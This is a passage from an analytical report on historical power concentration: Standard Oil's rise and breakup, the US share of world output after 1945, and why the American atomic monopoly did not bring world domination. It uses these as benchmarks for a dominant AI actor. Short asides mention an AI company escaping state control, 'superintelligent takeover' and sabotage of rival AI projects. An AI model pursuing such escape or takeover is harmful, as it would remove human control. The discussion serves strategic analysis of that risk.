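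He then searched the trial record for testimony about every refinery Standard was known to have bought, and reported finding no case in which it had used predatory pricing to force a refiner out. The closest case was a price war in Colorado in the early 1890s, which he interpreted as a quarrel within a cartel. Two local refining companies had agreed to sell only to Standard's affiliate, and their shareholders then built another refinery to sell more.

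McGee also suggested comparing what Standard paid with what the properties were worth, and his own material allows a rough test. Lewis Emery, a hostile witness, built a refinery in Philadelphia for $350,000, including land and wharves, and sold it to Standard seven years later for $275,000. He admitted that refineries commonly lost 10% to 15% of their value each year, which would have left this one worth $110,000 to $170,000. Emery complained that he could not get crude, but he does not seem to have sold at a distress price.

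Leslie replies that McGee never compared Standard's prices with its costs, the only way to show that Standard did not sell below cost. When a former employee described a price war in Paris, Illinois, and a current employee denied it, McGee treated the denial as enough to dismiss the story. The Supreme Court (1911) called much of the testimony confusing and conflicting. McGee's article still became very influential. Dalton and Esposito (2007), in *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil*, write that it appears to be a foundation of the Supreme Court's modern position on predatory pricing.

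Predatory pricing is a poor explanation for Standard's rise to 90% of the market, because in 1870 the company had only about a tenth of it and no monopoly profits to pay for price wars. Leslie is right that missing evidence does not prove innocence, and a local price war might have paid for itself by frightening refiners elsewhere into selling. But at most, the tactic helped Standard defend a position it had gained in other ways.

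### The railroad cartel

Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, offer a better explanation for the 1870s. They argue that Standard gained its monopoly by helping the railroads form a cartel. Anyone with a little money could build a refinery, but so few could build a railroad from the oil regions to the coast that the existing railroads could charge high rates if they stopped competing. But each railroad was tempted to cut its rates secretly to take more than its agreed share of the traffic.

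As the dominant refiner, Standard could remove the railroads' temptation to cheat on their cartel. If one railroad carried more than its agreed share of oil, Standard moved some of its own shipments to the others until the shares were restored, so a railroad gained nothing by cheating. In return, the railroads charged other refiners more, which made those refiners readier to sell to Standard and discouraged new ones from starting. As Standard's share of refining grew, it could police the cartel more effectively, and its help became more valuable to the railroads.

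The South Improvement contract supports this account because it required each favoured refiner to act as an "evener" and divide its shipments according to the railroads' formula. Rockefeller testified that such agreements often made Standard ship to Philadelphia when it would have preferred New York.

Defenders of Standard have a simpler explanation for its rebates, that the railroads were sharing the savings from its large and regular shipments. Klein (2012), in *The "Hub-and-Spoke" Conspiracy that Created the Standard Oil Monopoly*, attributes this view to Michael Reksulak and William Shughart, but says nearly everyone now accepts that preferential rates were crucial to Standard's growth. Rebates were common, and one refiner told the court that everybody got them in the early 1870s.

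Crane concludes that savings justified some of the payments but not all. Nobody has shown that the rebates were proportionate to the savings. Rockefeller also worked to stop the railroads from giving independents the same discounts, which would have been unnecessary if Standard alone could earn them. The New York Central paid Standard 18 cents a barrel for storing independents' oil, which could plausibly be a storage fee. But it also paid Standard 10% of a freight rate, which depended on the length of the journey and had little to do with how much storage the oil used.

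Granitz and Klein say that Standard had no independent market power in refining, even with a 90% share, and that its control over prices vanished whenever the railroad cartel broke down. The cartel explains Standard's dominance in later decades less well, because long-distance pipelines were replacing railroads by the early 1880s and Standard still had 82% of refining capacity in 1899. Standard's own pipelines probably replaced the railroads as the part of the business that rivals found hardest to enter.

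### What Standard could do with its share

While the cartel held, Standard could pay less for crude and charge more for refined oil than a competitive market would have allowed. But its prices were lower where it faced competitors. Tarbell's chapter on prices, available as Observatory's *The Price of Oil*, argues that American customers also paid for Standard's price wars abroad.

Even where competition was weak, Standard had to be careful about raising prices. Tarbell thought its executives had learned this from their attempts to push up prices in 1872, 1876 and 1880. In a passage that PageTutor reproduces, she wrote that very high prices weakened the market and drew in competitors, so Standard could keep its power over prices only by using it modestly. From 1882 to 1906 it earned about $839 million, or about $34 million a year. This was an enormous profit for one company but only about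 0.2% of American national product around 1900.

Standard's size could also make it expensive to attack rivals. James Lee, an executive of the rival Pure Oil, testified in the antitrust case that Standard had squeezed independent refiners in 1895 by bidding up the price of crude. McGee points out that Standard was buying 90% of the crude in question, so it would have paid most of the extra cost itself.

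### How the share fell

Standard first lost a large part of its market share within a few years of its peak. Between 1876 and 1882 American crude output roughly tripled, mainly because of the Bradford field in Pennsylvania, and Standard could not build pipelines and tanks fast enough to take all the oil. The rest supplied new companies such as Tidewater, and by 1884 Standard's share of refining capacity had fallen to about 75%. It regained some of that share, partly by moving quickly into the next big fields, in Ohio and Indiana.

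Standard did not do the same on the Gulf Coast, where production took off after 1900. Williamson and colleagues give three usual explanations: Texas had brought an antitrust action against Standard's main marketing affiliate in the state, the local crude yielded little kerosene, and Standard's managers saw better investments elsewhere. Standard bought only about 10% of the region's oil, and most of the rest went to other companies, including two newcomers, Gulf Oil and the Texas Company. Standard moved fast in Kansas and Oklahoma but still controlled only about 45% of the crude there, and it controlled 29% in California.

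The shift to new products also hurt Standard Oil. Kerosene fell from about 85% of American refinery output around 1879 to 37% in 1909, by which time fuel oil, the product in which Standard did worst, had reached 39%.

| Product | Standard's share, 1899 | Standard's share, 1906–11 |
|---|---|---|
| Kerosene | 85% | 75% |
| Gasoline | 85% | 66% |
| Fuel oil | 85% | 31% |
| Lubricants | 40% | 55% |

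The fuel oil market grew so quickly that Standard could roughly double its sales and still lose most of the market. Some of the new firms did not need refineries to make fuel oil, because Gulf Coast crude could be sold as fuel after the sun had evaporated its lightest parts.

The federal government sued in 1906, when Standard's share of refining capacity had already fallen to 70%. A circuit court ordered the company's dissolution in 1909, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order in 1911, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil v. United States* (2025). Taking 90% as the peak, Standard lost 20 percentage points before the suit and another six before the final decision. Its capacity fell from nine times that of all other refiners combined to less than twice.

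Competition caused most of the decline in Standard's share, but the law contributed. Texas's legal action was one reason Standard stayed out of the Gulf Coast, and from 1903 federal law also penalised shippers who accepted discriminatory railroad rates. Without the 1911 decision, Standard would probably have remained the largest refiner for years, with a shrinking share.

### The Alcoa threshold

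In *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey v. United States* (1911), the Supreme Court held that the law forbade unreasonable restraints of trade and that Standard's combination was one. The Court did not set a market share at which a company becomes a monopoly.

In a later case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit wrote that over 90% of a market is enough for a monopoly, that 60% or 64% is doubtful, and that 33% is certainly not enough. Congress had authorised his court, a federal appeals court in New York, to decide the case because so many Supreme Court justices had worked on it as lawyers that the Court lacked a quorum, according to EBSCO's *Alcoa Is Convicted of Violating the Sherman Antitrust Act*.

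These numbers were different measurements of Alcoa's share, so the verdict depended on how Hand defined the market. Alcoa supplied over 90% of the new aluminium ingot sold or used in the United States. Counting recycled metal as competition reduced its share to about 64%, and also leaving out the ingot that Alcoa used in its own factories reduced it to 33%. Hand chose the first measure, partly because Alcoa had made much of the metal that came back as scrap.

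By Hand's threshold, Standard Oil was clearly a monopoly in 1880, but it was doubtful whether it still was by 1911, when it had 64% of refining capacity. However, his threshold concerns only control over the price of one product.

### Power over a market and power over a state

Standard could raise a refiner's freight costs, refuse to carry his oil or buy his business. It could not tax him, conscript him or make the law that governed their disputes. Governments held all three powers over Standard and its owners, even though the company was very rich and many of the officials who opposed it had comparatively little power. Pennsylvania, for example, stopped the South Improvement scheme within months by suspending a charter.

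A single state had more trouble than the national government in controlling a company that operated in dozens of states. Ohio's supreme court ordered the Standard Oil trust to dissolve in 1892, but the same people kept control of its companies. In 1899 they reorganised the companies under a New Jersey holding company, which that state's laws allowed. Even the national government did not get a final order against Standard until 1911, 21 years after the Sherman Antitrust Act, and Standard held more than two-thirds of American refining for most of that time.

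The order split Standard into more than thirty companies and removed 57% of the New Jersey parent's net value, but the owners kept their wealth. Rockefeller kept about a quarter of the shares in the successor companies, and most of those shares roughly doubled in value, so he had little reason to go to extremes to resist the order.

He also could not resist by force. Standard's title to its refineries, pipelines and shares depended on the same courts that ordered its dissolution. An AI company that could outgrow the rest of the economy or defend itself without a state might not depend on the courts in this way, but Standard, with about 1% of national output and no army, was far from being able to do either.

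## How much of the world economy did the United States hold after 1945?

Unlike Standard Oil, the United States in 1945 had armed forces, the power to tax and a large share of total world output. That share was 27% in 1950, according to the best-known estimate. The often-quoted figure of half is too high for total output, about right for manufacturing and too low for gold.

### Half of what?

David McNally writes in *Global Slump* that the American economy was half the size of the economies of Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union combined in 1939, and larger than all of them combined by the end of the war. He adds that American factories then accounted for half of the world's manufacturing. Both passages are quoted in a sociologist's blog post, *US Militarization and GDP* (2013).

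An older version comes from George Kennan, the diplomat who ran policy planning at the State Department. In the *Report by the Policy Planning Staff* of February 1948, he wrote that "we have about 50% of the world's wealth" but only 6.3% of its population. He gave no source and did not define wealth, which usually means accumulated property, not a year's output. If he meant income, his figures imply that the average American had about 15 times as much as the average person elsewhere. Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, implies a multiple of about six for 1950. Kennan was arguing for restraint in Asia, not trying to measure the world economy. He thought such a disparity would make Americans the object of envy there.

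| Measure | Year | American share | Ratio to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output, purchasing power parity | 1950 | 27% | 1 to 2.7 |
| World output, probably at market exchange rates | 1960 | 40% | 1 to 1.5 |
| World industrial production | 1948 | 45% | 1 to 1.2 |
| World gold reserves | 1945 | 61% | 1.5 to 1 |

The first figure is Maddison's, and the second comes from The Dupuy Institute's *U.S. versus The World (GDP)* (2018). The industrial figure is from *Chickens home to roost*, a chapter on the postwar American economy. Bairoch's estimate of the manufacturing share in 1953 is almost the same, but the share was probably closer to half in 1945, before Europe and Japan had repaired their factories. Kennedy reports that the United States held $20 billion of the world's $33 billion in gold when the war ended.

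McNally's comparison of whole economies is harder to defend. It may have been true briefly in 1945, but by 1950 American output was only about 65% of the combined output of Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union, on Maddison's figures.

### How prices, countries and dates move the figure

Maddison puts American output in 1950 at $1,456 billion in 1990 dollars, about 27% of the world's $5,330 billion. As *The Trajectory of the United States in the World-System* explains, he uses purchasing power parity instead of market exchange rates. Exchange rates mainly reflect the prices of goods that countries trade, so they undervalue haircuts, rents and building work in poor countries.

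Suppose market exchange rates valued everyone else's output at half of Maddison's figure. American output stays at $1,456 billion, output elsewhere falls from $3,874 billion to $1,937 billion, and the American share rises to 43%. The one-half discount is only illustrative, but the result is not far from published estimates. An adviser to Michael Dukakis, the Democratic presidential candidate, wrote in the Los Angeles Times (1988) that the United States had between a third and two-fifths of world product in the 1950s, depending on the base year.

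The American share also depends on which countries are counted. Statistics for communist countries were scarce and hard to compare, so some totals for the period leave them out. Without the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China, Maddison's world total falls to $4,395 billion and the American share rises to 33%. Halving the value of the remaining foreign output as well raises the share to almost exactly 50%.

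The year matters because in 1945 American war production was still high and much of Europe and Asia was in ruins. In Maddison's series, American output was about 13% higher in 1945 than in 1950. In the current official American series, which weights prices differently, it was about the same in both years. If output in the rest of the world was a fifth lower in 1945 than in 1950, the American share was between 32% and 35%, depending on the series.

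| Basis | American share |
|---|---|
| Maddison, 1950 | 27% |
| The same, without communist countries | 33% |
| 1945, with output elsewhere a fifth below 1950 | 32–35% |
| 1950, with other countries' output at half value | 43% |
| 1950, half value and without communist countries | 50% |

Which of these shares is most useful depends on the question. Market rates are better for judging what a country can buy or lend abroad, which mattered after 1945 because the United States was supplying dollars to countries that badly needed them. Purchasing power parity is better for judging how many soldiers and workers an economy can support at home, so it gives a fairer picture of what the United States faced in a land war in Asia.

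### What the share secured

The United States used its position to write rules, which Britain had seldom tried to do. In July 1944, 44 governments met at Bretton Woods and agreed to found the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, wanted the system to press creditor countries as well as debtors, but the United States, the main creditor, refused. Members fixed their currencies against the dollar, and the United States promised to sell gold to foreign governments at $35 an ounce. The United States supplied nearly a third of the Fund's resources, and votes depended largely on contributions.

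American terms did not always work, even with close allies. In 1946 the United States lent Britain $3.75 billion on condition that holders of sterling could soon exchange it freely for dollars. Britain complied in July 1947 but lost reserves so fast that it suspended convertibility after about five weeks. For the next decade, the United States tolerated European controls that discriminated against American goods.

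It had better results with Marshall aid, the grants and loans that helped western Europe rebuild. The aid totalled about $13 billion from 1948 to 1952, equal to some 5% of a single year's American output. Kennan complained in the planning report that Congress was setting the programme up as a technical business operation, which would make it hard to use aid tactically. He still thought that the mere availability of so much help would strengthen western Europeans in their struggle to stay independent.

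The United States, Canada and ten European countries founded NATO in 1949, and the United States signed a security treaty with Japan in 1951. These alliances changed the economic balance more than any plausible revision to the estimated American share would. On Maddison's figures, Western Europe, Japan, the United States and the other rich English-speaking countries produced 60% of world output in 1950, although a few of these countries were neutral. The Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China produced about 18%.

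The dollar also let Washington coerce its allies. When Britain and France invaded Egypt in 1956 to retake the Suez Canal, the United States blocked financial support for sterling until Britain agreed to withdraw. Nineteenth-century Britain had no comparable leverage over another great power.

### What it did not secure

The United States had less success with countries that did not need its money or would not accept its terms. The Soviet economy in 1950 was about 35% as large as the American one, but Soviet troops occupied most of Eastern Europe. Stalin refused Marshall aid and made the governments under his control refuse it too. The United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1948. Its atomic monopoly did not make Stalin give way either.

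Kennan acknowledged these limits in his report, writing that the government lacked the weapons to confront communist movements in other countries directly, and that sending American troops against local communists would usually be risky and profitless. He hoped to use Soviet caution instead. If communist gains in Greece or Italy brought American bases closer to the Soviet Union, it might restrain the local parties to protect its security.

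The United States gave China's Nationalist government about $2 billion in grants and credits after the war with Japan ended, but the Communists still won the civil war in 1949. Kennan had already advised getting out of what he called unsound commitments in China. He expected many Asian peoples to fall under Soviet influence for a time, and he thought preventing this would take far more effort than Americans would accept.

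The Korean War was a more direct test. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and by October American-led forces had pushed most of the way to the Chinese border. China, whose economy was about a sixth the size of America's, then sent in troops and drove them back. The war ended in 1953 with an armistice line close to the original border, so the United States had saved South Korea but failed to unite the peninsula.

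The United States did not use its full power in the Korean War. President Truman refused to extend the war to China, partly because he feared a wider war with the Soviet Union. Korea is therefore weak evidence about what a country with 27% of world output could do if it used all its power. It is better evidence about how such a country acts when it would have to risk unlimited losses for a limited gain.

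### Why the share fell

By Maddison's figures, the American share of world output fell from 27.3% in 1950 to 22.1% in 1973, because the American economy grew 2.4-fold while the world economy tripled. Annual growth averaged 3.9% in the United States, 4.8% in western Europe and 9.3% in Japan.

The Dupuy Institute attributes much of the fall in the American share to growth in western Europe and Japan, but in Maddison's data, of the two, only Japan's share rose. It went from 3.0% to 7.8% of the world total, rising nearly as much as the American share fell. Western Europe's share slipped from 26.2% to 25.6%, because fast growth in Germany and Italy did not quite make up for slow growth in Britain.

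At market exchange rates, the fall in the US share looks larger and happens later. The Dupuy Institute gives 39% for 1970 and 26% for 1980. GZERO Media (2017), using World Bank figures, gives 36.4% for 1970 and 24.6% for 2016. Faster growth elsewhere cannot explain the 13-point drop in the Dupuy figures, since the rest of the world would have had to outgrow the United States by about 6% a year. Much of the drop reflects a fall in the dollar, which lost half its value against the German mark during the 1970s, rather than a loss of relative productive capacity.

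American policy helped other countries recover. In *Résumé of World Situation*, Kennan warned against the United States opposing Soviet expansion almost alone and wanted to restore something of a balance of power in Europe and Asia. His 1948 planning report recommended letting Japan's economy become an important force in the region again. The political scientist Robert Keohane later described American aid and tolerance of discrimination against American exports as short-term sacrifices for a stable order in which the United States would have the most influence.

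By sharing growth with its allies, the United States gave up part of its lead over them but kept the coalition's lead over its main rivals. In Maddison's figures, US output went from about 1.6 times the combined output of the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China in 1950 to 1.3 times in 1973, while the output of the wider Western group stayed at about 3.4 times theirs. Some of the allies' recovery would have happened anyway, since Europe and Japan had skilled workers and established institutions, and it is hard to see how the United States could have stopped it without making enemies of them.

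### Was this decline?

By the early 1980s, many American political scientists thought the United States had lost its hegemony or was losing it. This worried supporters of hegemonic stability theory, which ties open trade to a strong leader. Robert Gilpin, for example, wrote in 1981 that the American-led order was in disarray. Cohen (2008), in *International Political Economy*, separates two questions in the debate that followed: whether American hegemony was declining, and whether a stable world economy needed a hegemon.

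Russett (1985), in *The mysterious case of vanishing hegemony*, mainly answered the first. He distinguished a country's power base (its resources) from its control over outcomes. The American power base had shrunk relatively, but he thought American control had not declined substantially, especially if one counted security as well as trade and money. The leading capitalist countries were still at peace with one another, and the West still contained the Soviet Union. He thought focusing on a few narrow issues made decline look more plausible than it was.

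Russett also disputed the common view that the United States generously provided benefits that everyone shared. He argued that many of the benefits went particularly to the United States itself, which helped to explain how it kept so much control with a smaller share. These benefits included "cultural hegemony", the spread of American ideas and tastes.

Two years later, the British scholar Susan Strange (1987) went further, arguing in *The Persistent myth of lost hegemony* that power lies in the structures within which others have to act. She concluded that the United States was dominant in all four structures she named: security, production, finance and knowledge.

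Strange's best example was the dollar. She thought that running deficits for 25 years with impunity showed American strength, while declinists took the deficits as a sign of weakness. In August 1971, President Nixon stopped selling gold to foreign governments for dollars. Declinists saw this as the end of the Bretton Woods system, but Strange saw it as proof that the United States could break its own promise and still have the world accept its money. Both descriptions are fair, because the United States could no longer meet its obligations in gold, but no other country could penalize it much for defaulting on them.

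Her claim about production is weaker. A reader of *Can you guess the source?* (2011), a blog post praising the article, objected that companies based in the United States are not the same as the American government, and that if the government had controlled world production, it would not have let so many factories move abroad. The blogger replied that strong companies still give a state the means to project power, which is true but a much smaller claim than that the state controls production.

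Helen Milner and Jack Snyder complained that Strange's evidence did not prove her case. In a short reply, also titled *The Persistent Myth of Lost Hegemony*, Strange (1988) answered that conclusive evidence could exist in theory but would be too difficult to collect. Winecoff (2020), in *"The persistent myth of lost hegemony," revisited*, took up part of that task by measuring how prominent the leading states are in networks of finance, trade, security and knowledge.

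The argument reached a wider public through Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*. Huntington (1988), in *The U.S.: Decline or Renewal?*, described this period as the peak of a fifth wave of "declinism" since the 1950s and thought that large deficits and the stock market crash of October 1987 had made readers receptive to the book. The declinists' main economic worry was military spending. An essay in The New York Review of Books argued that although $300 billion a year had bought security, it had also drawn scientists, engineers and capital away from civilian industry. Nye, in *Soft Power*, agreed that the United States was less powerful than in 1945 but called comparisons with late Victorian Britain inappropriate.

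Part of the disagreement was about which year to use as the starting point. Maddison gives the United States 18.9% of world output in 1913, 27.3% in 1950 and 21.4% in 2001, so its share in 2001 was lower than in 1950 but still higher than in 1913. War had raised the share by damaging competing economies, and much of the later fall was a return to normal. Russett and Strange were right that American influence did not fall in proportion to the country's share of output. The dollar's international role and the alliances outlasted the conditions in which the United States had established them, and a benchmark based only on output would miss this.

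### Beckley's alternative to total output

The political scientist Michael Beckley has a different objection to measuring power by output. *The Power of Nations* (2018) argues that total output counts a country's resources without subtracting what it must spend to feed, police and protect its people. A poor country with a billion inhabitants may produce a great deal and have little left for anything else. An earlier interview in American Heritage about the decline debate also noted that enormous subsistence economies were unimpressive in terms of power.

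Ideally, Beckley would subtract these costs directly, but there is too little historical data for that. Instead, he multiplies total output by output per head, as ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled* describes. Total output measures the size of an economy, and output per head is a proxy for its efficiency. If two countries produce the same amount but one has half as many people, the less populous one scores twice as high.

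Maddison's estimates show how much this changes some familiar comparisons.

| Comparison | Ratio of output | Ratio on Beckley's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Britain to China, 1870 | 0.5 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| Germany to Russia, 1913 | 1 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| United States to Soviet Union, 1950 | 2.9 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 |
| United States to China, 1950 | 6.1 to 1 | 132 to 1 |

The first two rows support Beckley. China's economy was almost twice as large as Britain's in 1870, but Britain had already beaten China in two wars. Germany and Russia had similar total output in 1913, but Russia collapsed first in the war that followed.

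Beckley tested the measure in three ways. He studied long rivalries in which one side had more gross resources but the other had more left over, including those between Britain and China and between the United States and the Soviet Union. He then compared how well different measures predicted the winners of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years, and his was more accurate than gross indicators. Finally, he reran recent studies from leading journals with his measure in place of the usual index, which includes population, troops, steel and energy use. This improved the statistical fit of most of the studies.

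This is good evidence that output per head contains information that total output misses, but not that multiplying the two is the right way to combine them. By this measure, Britain was 1.7 times as powerful as the Soviet Union in 1950, which few people at the time would have believed. Adding India's output and population to Britain's in 1870 lowers the score by about 40%, which implies that Britain would have been stronger without India, even though India's taxes and troops made it stronger.

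The measure also makes the American record after 1945 harder to explain. In 1950 the United States produced about two-thirds as much as Britain, the Soviet Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, India and China combined, but on Beckley's measure it had nearly twice their total. If he is right, the American lead was much larger than the 27% share suggests, yet the United States could not defeat a Chinese army in Korea with the losses and risks it was willing to accept.

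## Why did the American atomic monopoly not lead to world domination?

From July 1945 to August 1949, every atomic bomb in the world was American. No other lead compared in this report reached a share of 100%. Yet in those four years the Soviet Union took full control of Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb. The American arsenal was small and hard to deliver, and American officers doubted that it could defeat the Soviet Union by itself. American leaders also did not want to start a war to keep their monopoly.

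### How many bombs there were

| Year | US bombs, official count | US bombs, older estimate | Soviet bombs, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |

In 1982, the historian David Alan Rosenberg published the official US stockpile totals for 1945 to 1948. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) made the later totals public. The older estimates come from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, and the Soviet estimates from CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

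The American share of the world's atomic bombs is a poor measure of how well armed the country was. The United States had far more bombs just after it lost its monopoly than at any time during it. In 1946 it had nine bombs, which were 100% of the world total. In 1950 it had 299, which were 98% of the total and about 60 times the Soviet stockpile.

Bomb production was slow at first. Many scientists had left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, and radiation damage to the reactors at Hanford forced operators to make less plutonium. Output rose after tests in the spring of 1948 showed how to get more bombs from the same material. Norris, Cochran and Arkin date the first mass-produced bomb to March 1949, five months before the first Soviet atomic test.

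Few Americans knew how small the arsenal was. Senator Brien McMahon, main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, asked in a 1949 speech, "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" He said that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others could answer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). When the commissioners reported to President Truman in April 1947, the United States probably had parts for seven bombs, and none was ready to use. The secrecy may have made the monopoly more impressive abroad, because other governments also had to guess the number.

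### Getting them to a target

Until 1949 nearly all American atomic bombs were copies of Fat Man, the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Each weighed more than 10,000 pounds, and Rosenberg found that it took 39 men over two days to assemble one. Crews could not store finished bombs for long because the batteries held their charge for only about a day and a half, and the polonium that helped start the chain reaction lost half its strength every 138 days.

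Only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry atomic bombs. The United States had 46 of them at the end of the war, 23 in working order at the end of 1946 and about 30 in 1948, all in one bomb group in New Mexico. Each carried a single bomb (Norris 2013, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*). The bomb was too large to load from the ground, so the crew lowered it into a pit, rolled the aircraft over it and hoisted the bomb in.

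A B-29 could not fly from the United States to the main Soviet cities and back, so planners counted on bases in Britain, around the Suez Canal and on Okinawa. They might have lost some of these bases early in a war. They also knew little about their targets, and relied heavily on old maps and on photographs that the German air force had taken during Germany's invasion.

The United States also lacked bomber crews who were ready to carry out an atomic attack. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of the Strategic Air Command, ordered his bombers to make a simulated night attack on Dayton, Ohio, using photographs about ten years old. He later said that not one aircraft completed the mission as planned. According to the official history *Building a Strategic Air Force* (Moody 1995), the decision to build a strong atomic striking force came only at the end of 1947, and tight budgets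 then limited the force until the Korean War.

### What the planners expected

In September 1945, planners in the Army Air Forces made the first systematic estimate of how many atomic bombs the United States would need. They listed 66 Soviet cities and calculated that destroying them would take 204 bombs, plus 20 for other targets. Assuming that only 48% of the bombs would be effective, they concluded that the country needed 466. By that standard, the 50 bombs the United States had in 1948 were enough to destroy about eight of the 66 cities.

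Later plans assigned fewer bombs to each city because planners were limited to the bombs they had or would soon get. One plan from 1948 aimed 50 bombs at 20 cities. TROJAN, from the end of that year, aimed 133 bombs at 70 cities, which was more bombs than the stockpile then held.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked a committee with two officers from each service what such an attack would achieve. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) assumed that the bombers would carry out the attack as planned. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people, cause four million other casualties and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. Damage to refineries would leave the Soviet Union critically short of aviation fuel.

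The committee did not think the bombing would end the war. Soviet industry could recover, and the attack would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor seriously weaken its leaders' control. For most Soviet citizens, the bombing would confirm what their government had told them about foreign powers and make them more willing to fight. The committee also expected the Soviet army to be able to advance quickly into western Europe and the Middle East despite the bombs.

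The committee still recommended using atomic bombs early in any war, because nothing else could do so much damage so fast. Its navy members had an interest in playing down what bombers could do, since the navy was competing with the Air Force for money, but its chairman, Hubert Harmon, was an Air Force general.

### Eastern Europe, the Baruch Plan and Berlin

American officials at first hoped the bomb would help in negotiations without anyone having to mention it. In September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes met the other foreign ministers in London to discuss peace treaties and the treatment of Romania and Bulgaria. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket. He conceded nothing important, and the conference ended without agreement.

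Over the next three years, communists took full control of the governments of Eastern Europe, ending with a coup in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. Soviet troops were already in or near these countries. To remove them, the United States would have had to fight a land war or bomb cities in the countries it wanted to free.

Truman suggested in his memoirs that a threat to use the bomb had made Stalin withdraw his troops from Iran in 1946. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich, 2017), a review of a book on nuclear coercion, says that Truman never made such a threat.

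The United States also tried to trade its monopoly for an international system of control. In June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mines to plutonium plants, and inspect every country. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

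The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with atomic weapons banned and existing ones destroyed first. Under Baruch's sequence, it would have had to admit inspectors and stop its bomb project while the Americans still had their weapons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* adds that Stalin saw that the Western powers could outvote him. In 1946 he could rely on only two of the eleven votes on the Security Council, his own and Poland's. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent.

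If the Baruch Plan had worked, it would have given one agency control of the most powerful weapon in the world. The agency would not have been a full singleton, because governments would have kept their armies and their power over everything else. The United States could not get even this by offering to give up its nine bombs. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, and he had little reason to abandon it in return for a promise.

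The Berlin blockade was a more direct confrontation. In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the land and water routes to the western half of the city. Truman sent about 60 B-29s to Britain, and newspapers took them for atomic bombers, but none had been modified to carry atomic bombs. At a meeting in July, he refused to hand atomic weapons over to the armed forces. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded Truman telling officials there that "this isn't a military weapon" and that its victims were women, children and unarmed people.

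The Western allies supplied Berlin by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The bomb did not persuade him to reopen the roads, since he held out for almost eleven months. It may have discouraged him from shooting down the transport planes, but he had other reasons to avoid a war so soon after World War II. Moody notes that American intelligence analysts often doubted that he wanted war.

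In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York lists the Czech coup, the Berlin blockade and the Chinese Communists' capture of Beijing in early 1949 among the events that alarmed Americans at the time. All three happened while the United States was the only atomic power.

### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, a little over four years after the first American test. American aircraft detected the fallout within days, and Truman announced the test in September.

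The American government had expected its monopoly to last longer. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable, which was almost four years too late. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years. Some of the project's scientists had predicted about five, which was much closer.

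Groves was too confident partly because he thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up most of the world's known high-grade supply. But the Soviet Union found poorer deposits at home, mined ore in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and captured a large stock of uranium in Germany in 1945. The attempt to control uranium probably delayed the Soviet bomb a little.

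Espionage shortened the monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of Fat Man, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, thinks espionage saved the Soviets one or two years and that they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it. They still had to build reactors and make plutonium, which took most of the time. They knew from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, and no security measure could have kept that secret.

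The Soviet Union was slower to build an arsenal than to test a bomb. It had about 50 weapons in 1952, as many as the United States had in 1948, and did not reach the 1949 American total until 1954 or 1955. Measured by stockpile size, the American lead was therefore four to five years and did not shrink at first, even though Soviet scientists started out knowing much more than the Americans had.

The mistaken forecasts also made it seem less urgent to decide whether to use the monopoly while it lasted. A government that expects to be the only atomic power until 1953 has little reason to make that decision in 1948.

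### The argument for preventive war

Some people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. In January 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were "ruthlessly realistic", it would destroy any country's capacity to make atomic weapons unless that country was a firm ally. Some recent proposals to deter a rival's AI project by threatening sabotage have a similar logic.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later helped lead the campaign against nuclear weapons, wanted to use the monopoly to create a world authority. In an October 1945 article, he proposed that the United States form a confederation and press the Soviet Union to join. If it refused after time to consider, he thought war would be justified and a pretext easy to find. In a November 1948 talk at Westminster School, he described a choice between war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, war afterwards, and submission.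 He later denied having supported preventive war, then admitted in a 1959 BBC interview that he had forgotten what he once said. His defenders point out that he mostly wanted to threaten war and expected Stalin to give way, but such a threat is useful only if the person making it is prepared for a refusal.

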